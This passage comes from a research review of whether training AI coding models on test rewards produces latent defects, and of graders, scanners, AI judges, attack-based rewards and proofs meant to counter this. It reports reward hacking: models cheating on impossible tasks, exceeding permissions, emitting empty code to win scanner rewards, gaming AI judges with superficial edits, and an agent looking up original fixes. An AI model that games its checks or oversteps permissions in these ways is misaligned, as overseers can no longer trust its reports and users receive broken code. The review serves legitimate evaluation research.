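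OpenAI tests a related behaviour, whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

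None of these rates measures how often ordinary code contains a latent defect. A model can pass an impossible problem only by cheating, whereas the invoice download can be written correctly. A model that never cheats could still write a download that mishandles December, because the next month falls in a new year.

The remedies also differ. A company can look for code that checks for the test customer and give it no reward, but code with the December fault would still get the same reward as before. Xiaomi's grader handles the two problems separately, first cancelling the reward for solutions that it confirms relied on leaked answers, then ranking the remaining passing solutions by quality.

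### Trends across released models

If training on tests steadily pushed models towards insecure code, the secure share of working code should fall as models pass more tests. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran four models on SusVibes, the benchmark of features that people first wrote insecurely. Each result is an average over three agent setups:

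| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 20% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 21% | 25% |

The best of these models produced nearly twice as much working code as the weakest, but the secure share stayed between 25% and 30%. This result and the nearly flat averages that Veracode reported until October 2026 make it seem more likely that training does little for security than that it makes security worse. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the models come from two companies and differ in many ways besides their training on tests.

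Other comparisons show improvement. On Endor Labs' version of the benchmark, the share of working code that is also secure has risen well above Claude Sonnet 4's level, and METR's maintainers saw code quality improve between two Claude models. *Beyond Passing Tests* includes new tests of thirteen current models, in which more capable models wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not more efficient code. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes every kind of hidden defect more common.

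These results don't rule out the possibility that training makes hidden defects more likely and that companies have partly offset the effect. Xiaomi, for example, used its quality ranking in the full training of two of its models. Someone who tested only the finished models would see the combined effect of the tests, the ranking and everything else in training. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate these effects.

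There is also evidence that models can write more secure code than they usually do. *SecPI* (2026) reports that reasoning models can already predict and prevent vulnerabilities. A small amount of extra training taught four open models to do this without a reminder, and the share of secure code rose by up to 23% on average. A reward that doesn't measure security gives a model little incentive to use this ability, so the finding fits a lack of incentive better than a lack of ability. It doesn't show that earlier training on tests had suppressed the ability.

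### Explanations that don't involve the reward

**Flawed human code** explains many of the faults that models have before any reinforcement learning. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which three coding models received further training on human-written Python. The models produced more code smells after this training, and the study's figures imply increases of about 5% in one model and 22% in the other two. After training on a version of the same code with the smells removed, they produced 61% to 83% fewer smells than after training on the original.

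That is good evidence of imitation because the faults changed when the researchers changed the examples. Earlier evidence was weaker. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) cites a study in which the most common smells in the training data were also the most common in the models' code, but that study didn't test for cause and effect. Large companies apply many data filters at once, and *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of this research, notes that one production-scale project didn't isolate the effect of each filter.

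Imitation and training on tests can also combine to cause hidden defects. Models almost certainly learned the unsafe way of writing a database query from human code. But the largest model in the SafeSQL experiment mostly avoided it until reinforcement learning began, so imitation alone can't explain the later collapse in safe queries.

Missing project context is a likely cause of duplicated code. An agent that never opens an online shop's checkout page can miss the sales tax function already there and write another. But missing context doesn't explain faults in short, self-contained programs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models functions averaging about ten lines, each with one or two small errors. The models had everything they needed for the repair. In one case, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added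 60, mostly to check and clean up the input.

**Vague requests** explain part of that behaviour. When Zhu and colleagues asked models only to fix the bug, the unnecessary changes amounted to roughly a fifth of the function. Asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible cut these changes by a third, and the repairs passed the tests slightly more often. The models could therefore make smaller repairs, but most of the excess remained despite a clear request. Clearer requests helped even less with security on SusVibes, where naming the weakness to avoid raised Claude Sonnet 4's secure score by only about three points.

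Vague requests can also harm training, because tests that check for unstated requirements give the model a misleading reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests improved a model's results on a broad set of coding evaluations. A comparison that changes only the wording of requests to an already trained model would miss this effect.

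**Hurried reviewers** can explain why faults survive a merge but not how they got into the code. The SafeSQL and SusVibes results involve no reviewers. The ten students in the experiment had the same time limit for both versions of the model, so haste can't explain why they accepted more of the model's wrong programs after it was trained. But the limit probably mattered, because reviewers with a whole afternoon might have found many of the faults in both versions' programs. If so, better-disguised faults and rushed reviews each increase the harm the other does.

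Producing more code increases the number of defects without making any program worse, but it can't explain a higher rate of repairs per merge, such as the one Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found in agents' work. Imitation, missing context, vague requests and training could all explain that rate. Studies of merged code can't isolate the effect of training because they don't vary how the agents were trained.

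### An experiment that could separate the causes

A company could take a version of one of its models saved just before reinforcement learning on code and make four copies. It would leave the first unchanged, train the second using ordinary tests as the reward, and train the third on the same tasks with a grader that also checks for security holes and trouble with later changes. It would train the fourth to imitate human solutions to those tasks. The three trained copies should get the same amount of training, and the company should repeat each run several times because runs with the same reward can turn out differently.

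All four copies would then solve the same new tasks. Half the requests would be complete, with notes about the project, and half would be brief and vague. The researchers would need checks that were not used in training, because otherwise a copy could look better merely because it had learned to satisfy its grader. These checks could include simulated attacks, inputs the original tests left out, and a second task that builds on the first. Experienced maintainers would also review some of the code without knowing its source, and would have either ten minutes or an hour for each change.

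Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Training on tests alone | Passing code gets worse than the untouched copy's, and the broader grader prevents most of the loss |
| Flawed human code | The untouched copy already has the faults, and imitation keeps them or adds more |
| Missing context or vague requests | Every copy has fewer faults when the request is complete |
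| Hurried reviewers | The copies have similar faults, and more get through in ten minutes than in an hour |
| Sheer volume | Faults per program stay the same, and only the total grows with output |

Several of these patterns could appear together. For example, training on tests might do little harm when requests are complete but much more when they are vague.

The comparison also has to allow for task difficulty. A trained model passes tasks that the untouched copy fails, and these may offer more chances for a hidden fault. The fairest measure would therefore use only tasks that both copies solve. A separate count over all tasks would show the total number of faults a user would receive.

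Such an experiment would need many more tasks than existing experiments use. Suppose 40% of the untouched copy's passing solutions have a hidden fault and training raises this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 1,500 passing solutions from each copy, even if every solution came from a different task. SafeSQL has 85 test tasks, which is enough to detect a very large change but not one of five percentage points.

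Researchers have already tried most parts of this design separately. For example, in an experiment with different security rewards, Le and colleagues repeated each training run three times and measured security with tests that the reward didn't use. A company that has saved copies of its models from before and after reinforcement learning could take a first step without training anything, by running both copies on the same tasks and publishing both sets of scores.

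## Can training and acceptance checks be made to count later costs?

Training and acceptance checks can account for some later problems. Developers can add a test to the grader for any problem they know how to test for, and familiar kinds of security holes are the best example. Static analysis and AI judges of code quality are easier to add, but models can raise both scores without writing better code. The effects of poor design are the hardest to include, because they depend on changes that nobody has requested yet.

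### Attacking the code during training

A grader for the online shop could request March's invoices as before, then send the malicious text in place of the month and check that customer 42 still sees only her own invoices. This test would reveal within minutes a flaw that an attacker might otherwise have exploited a year later.

*SecureVibe*, published in September 2026, uses a reward of this kind. An attempt earns 1 if it passes both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests, and −0.5 if it fails both. If all eight versions of the invoice download worked but only two resisted the attack, a reward for working code alone would score them equally, and the model would learn nothing. With *SecureVibe*'s reward, the mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.217, which gives each safe version an advantage of +1.73 and each unsafe one −0.58. If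 all eight work but none resists the attack, the scores are equal again and the model learns nothing.

A model can pass such a test by blocking the exact text of the attack while leaving the code vulnerable to a slightly different one. It can also look up the answer. The researchers' agent often searched online for the original fix when working on SusVibes, so they had to forbid it.

People also have to write the attacks, and AI-written tests can be wrong. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini repair its own code over five rounds, using security tests and expected results written by an AI attacker. By the last round, the share of programs that satisfied the attacker's tests had risen by 11.8 percentage points, but the share that were both working and secure on hidden tests written by people had fallen by 1.7 points.

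In their own system, Falcon, the attacker only has to write a script that attacks the program, not specify the right result. Falcon runs the script and examines a record of what the program did, such as which commands it ran. It discards scripts that fake the evidence, for example by opening a secret file themselves and then reporting a leak. With this feedback, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6%.

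### Counting static analysis warnings

Static analysis is much cheaper because nobody has to invent an attack. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, describe a simple reward based on it:

reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The security score starts at 1 and falls when Bandit, a scanner for Python code, finds something suspicious. The function score gives partial credit, including 0.4 for a program that runs without an error but prints nothing.

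An empty file runs without an error and contains nothing for Bandit to flag, so its reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.64. A program that passes every test but gets the lowest security score earns only 0.60. Sijwali and Saha's trial was too small to show whether a model would learn to exploit this. It used 20 prompts for each version of the model, and Bandit flagged nothing.

Yao and colleagues, who ran the SafeSQL experiment, also tried rewarding a model for quality alone. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the model learned to produce empty code or only comments. The same review cites a second project in which models learned that writing no code is always "secure".

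If the reward includes test results, a model gains little by submitting an empty file, but it can still rewrite a risky line so that the scanner no longer flags it. Human reviewers may also reject fixes that pass the scan. In a study that the review cites, they rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool.

### Asking an AI judge

A learned judge is an AI model that reads and scores code, for example on how clear it is or how well it fits the project. It could notice the copied sales tax calculation in the shop's invoice code, which the tests miss.

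The score reflects the judge's standard for good code, which can differ from people's. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a comparison in which AI readability scores had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another study, every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. A model that makes thousands of attempts during training may happen to produce superficial changes that raise its score, and then learn to repeat them.

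The review found no well-documented study that used a learned judge of readability and maintainability to train a model and then checked the result with independent measures. Xiaomi's experiment with quality ranking comes close, but its final reviewer applied the same criteria as the grader used in training.

For security, there is an independent check. Le and colleagues trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with rewards based half on unit tests and half on a security signal. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests of both function and security:

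| Security half of the reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned security judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analysis and learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Falcon's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Falcon's attacks and static analysis | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Falcon's attacks and learned judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model improved on the reward it was trained on. In the smaller model, the rewards from static analysis and from the learned judge kept rising while results on the hidden tests fell. Combining those two signals didn't help, but combining either one with real attacks worked better than using the attacks alone. A weak signal can therefore be useful when paired with one that is hard to game. Both models are much smaller than commercial ones, and a stronger model might gain less from the combination or find new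 ways to game it.

### Giving the code a later task

A grader could also simulate later maintenance. After the model writes the invoice download, a second agent would receive the project and a new request, such as changing the tax rate. The first model's reward would depend partly on whether that change worked, so the copied calculation could lower that reward.

Follow-up tasks can reveal problems that static scores miss. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a benchmark that changes a program's requirements after an AI system writes it. Some systems scored well on a standard maintainability index, but their programs became less correct after the change. One system that settles the design before writing any code modestly raised the success rate after such changes, from 59.5% to 62.5%.

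Using follow-up tasks as a training reward would take a lot of compute and give a noisy signal. Eight versions of the download with three follow-up tasks each would need 24 further agent runs, and a single failure might be due to a hard task or bad luck. Running the same follow-up from a reference solution, as SWE-Maintain does, would show how hard the task is but would require even more runs.

A model could game a reward based on follow-up tasks by preparing for the kinds of task used in training, perhaps by adding settings that no customer will need. If the same model writes the code and extends it, training might also favour a style that the model handles well but people find confusing. Since most of the loss in SWE-Maintain came from code that already failed tests, the reward might also improve correctness more than design.

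### A fair comparison of existing techniques

Many researchers say they have found ways to make AI-written code better, but few check for side effects. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, covers 628 studies of techniques meant to make such code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 measured any of these qualities besides the one they were trying to improve.

Its author, Prashank Kadam of the software company Cerby, then tested ten techniques on four models, allowing each technique the same number of model calls. The main comparison was with a simple method called best-of-n, in which the model writes several programs and a script discards those that fail the visible tests. Of the rest, the script keeps the one with the fewest scanner warnings.

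Kadam found that, with four model calls, best-of-n matched or beat each of five alternatives in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures that best-of-n does not use to choose a program. The alternatives were asking for better code, planning first, self-criticism, an AI reviewer and looking up good examples. With only one call, asking the model for higher quality increased maintainability warnings per line on all four models.

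Another technique feeds scanner warnings back to the model so that it can fix them. It removed more warnings than best-of-n, but had much less effect on real attacks. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5, with the two measures taken on different sets of tasks:

| Method | Programs with a security warning | Programs that work and resist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7% | 58.5% |
| Best of four attempts | 31.2% | 60.5% |
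| Repeatedly fixing scanner warnings | 13.8% | 61.5% |

The share of programs with a scanner warning fell by about two-thirds, while the share that worked and resisted attacks rose by only three points, which is within the 4.6-point margin of error. A team that checked only scanner warnings would greatly overestimate the improvement.

Kadam also trained two of the models with a reward for passing tests without any warnings. The models did not start writing empty code, and they produced fewer warnings than best-of-n. But they did no better than best-of-n at writing programs that work and resist attacks.

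In a broader comparison, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on one mid-sized model. Only one was clearly better than best-of-n on its main measure, and chance alone would produce about two such results. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 led to fewer detected flaws than best-of-n, but only six increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

Most of the tasks were short Python functions, so the results may not apply to agents in large projects. AI models did the first screening of the studies and extracted the data, although Kadam reviewed their decisions and a colleague independently checked a sample. The comparison is still more informative than the individual studies, because they often gave a new technique more computing than the techniques it was compared with.

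### Teaching a model to look for security risks

*SecureVibe* first compared two agents on tasks for which both had written working code. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the security risks behind the request. It tended to stop once the functional tests passed.

The researchers therefore trained a model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on four kinds of task: writing a feature from an ordinary request, doing the same with added guidance about the relevant weakness, identifying the security requirements before any coding, and writing tests that distinguish a vulnerable version from a safe one. Of the 1,648 training examples, only 95 were about planning and 110 about testing.

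They followed this with one of two further stages. The first was reinforcement learning with the reward described above, which worked best where the model already succeeded fairly often. About 30% of its attempts at building web applications passed both kinds of test, compared with 15% of its attempts at adding features to existing projects, so it had fewer successes to learn from there.

In the second stage, one copy of the model received a description of the weakness as a hint, while another received only the ordinary request. Training made the second copy's choices more like the first's. The model can learn this way even when every attempt fails.

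The hint-trained version improved most on kinds of vulnerability that were absent from its training. SusVibes has 78 tasks with such vulnerabilities:

| Result on the 78 tasks | Before training | After training with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | 16 (20.5%) | 30 (38.5%) |
| Working and secure | 6 (7.7%) | 15 (19.2%) |
| Working but insecure | 10 (12.8%) | 15 (19.2%) |

The 11.5-point gain in code that both worked and was secure suggests that the model learned to look for risks in general, as well as to apply particular fixes. But latent security defects also rose, from 10 to 15, because the model completed more tasks. Half of its working code on these tasks was still insecure.

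### Does security have to cost function?

The share of working code also rose, by 13.6 points on SusVibes as a whole. On SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't test for security, the score of the version trained only on examples rose from 60.9% to 65.0%. A model can therefore improve at both security and function.

The functional gains don't prove that learning about security improves a model's coding in general. The training examples came from stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.7, and imitating their work could improve any kind of coding.

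A more informative comparison within the study is with another copy of the model, trained on a similar number of examples from the same sources but without the planning and testing tasks. On new web applications, the copy trained on all four kinds of task wrote code that both worked and was secure 32.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the other copy. It also wrote working code more often, 47.7% of the time compared with 43.4%. When adding features to existing projects, though, neither copy wrote secure code more often than the model without this training.

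Making code secure still conflicts somewhat with making it work. The hint stage raised security but slightly lowered the share of working code on both validation sets, and the researchers think the hints made the model focus too much on security. The differences were only one or two points. Earlier methods sometimes caused larger losses in working code. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites one that left a model solving 28.7% of a set of programming problems, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training.

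Repairing finished code can also improve both function and security. Le and colleagues used Falcon to attack code that agents had written for SusVibes, then returned the successful attacks so the code could be repaired. The share of solutions that worked rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and the share that were both working and secure rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points.

### Checks before a merge

Teams that have no control over a model's training can still change their acceptance checks. The simplest check is to rerun all the earlier tests, including those for parts of the project that the change wasn't meant to affect. Wang and colleagues caught some of the wrong SWE-bench Verified patches this way. But rerunning the shop's tests would miss both the December fault and the copied tax calculation.

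A second AI model can review the change, but its value depends on how many faults it catches and how often it flags sound code. Le and colleagues measured both rates for several security checks, using attacks with known outcomes on 119 small programming tasks. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 changes, on the assumption that 50 of them contain a hole:

| Check | Holes caught | Safe cases flagged | Real and false alarms in 1,000 changes |
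|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL reads the code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 17 real, 171 false |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash reads the code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 37 real, 354 false |
| GPT-5.2 reads the code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 36 real, 479 false |
| GPT-5.2 reads a record of the attack | 99.8% | 23.9% | 50 real, 227 false |
| Falcon's full check of that record | 99.8% | 2.7% | 50 real, 26 false |

If GPT-5.2 reviewed the code by reading it, someone would have to investigate more than 500 alarms to find 36 security holes, and the review would miss 14 others. Developers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

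The results in the bottom two rows are much better partly because the check starts with the right attack, which in practice someone or something has to find first. The rates also apply to security faults in small programs, not to reviews of whole pull requests, where an AI reviewer must understand the project. GPT-5.2 is an older model, so current ones may do better.

An independent security review tries to find attacks that work against the code. On SusVibes, Falcon used the same AI model to write the code and review it, so the review probably missed some of the flaws the model had missed while writing. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82.6% of the final solutions were acceptable on function, but only 24.9% were acceptable on both function and security. A different model or a human specialist might find more attacks, and Le and colleagues report that stronger attackers with more tries succeeded more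 often.

A scanner is a poor substitute for such a review when agents keep revising the same code. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which adding a static analysis scanner to repeated AI revisions raised the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%. The scanner's rules match bad patterns, so they can miss the removal of a protective check.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover far more cases than a set of tests. Someone states a property, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and writes a mathematical argument that it holds for every input in a given range. A separate program then checks each step of the argument.

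Such proofs used to be too laborious for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs of security properties that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. For some libraries, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found, so the work also removed latent defects.

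Many of a proof's limits are written into the property it proves. In one result, Claude proved that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error, provided that they run in a single thread and the input is no larger than a fixed size. This bounded proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs or other programs that use the library, and it doesn't show that the test programs' output is correct.

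A bounded proof can still cover every case if the inputs are limited. A year has only twelve months, so a proof that the invoice download handles months 1 to 12 correctly would rule out the December fault. But code proved free of memory errors could still charge the wrong tax, and even a proof that the tax is correct today would not address the second copy of the calculation.

### Waiting for real outcomes

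The most accurate reward would be based on what happens to code after developers merge it. A company could lower the reward for changes that developers later fix or revert, and raise it for changes that cause no trouble.

The results would arrive slowly, and for only part of the model's work. A training method that compares eight attempts at an invoice download needs a score for each, but a project will merge at most one of them, so nobody will learn what problems the other seven would have caused later.

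The signal would also be noisy. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most later fixes in the same file repair something else, so a reward based on such fixes would mostly penalize the model for defects other people introduced. Checking each repair individually gives a better signal but leaves few events to learn from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repair rate from 4% to 3%, a company would need to follow about 5,300 merges before the improvement and another 5,300 after it.

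A model could also game a reward based on real outcomes. Code that hides its errors produces fewer complaints, and code that developers are afraid to change receives fewer fixes. Real outcomes are probably less useful for scoring individual attempts than for finding new tests, which a grader can then run millions of times.

### Faults that no present check anticipates

Some later costs depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. In SWE-Maintain's parse_crontab example, the agent's repair worked until the project added code that relied on a definition the agent had left out. A grader could test the repair against that addition, but it can't test against every change a project might make.

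Other faults break rules that nobody has written down. If the shop's owner assumes that only the accounts team can see refunds but never says so, there is no standard for a test, proof or reviewer to check the code against. Similarly, today's security tests can't check for new kinds of attack, because they cover only known weaknesses.

Gradual decline, as in the shop's delivery function, is also hard to catch when code is merged. A team can set a limit on complexity, but the agent may respond by splitting the function into pieces that together are just as hard to follow.

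Once such a problem has surfaced, developers can often write a check for it. The check helps with later changes, but someone still has to find the same problem in code that is already merged.
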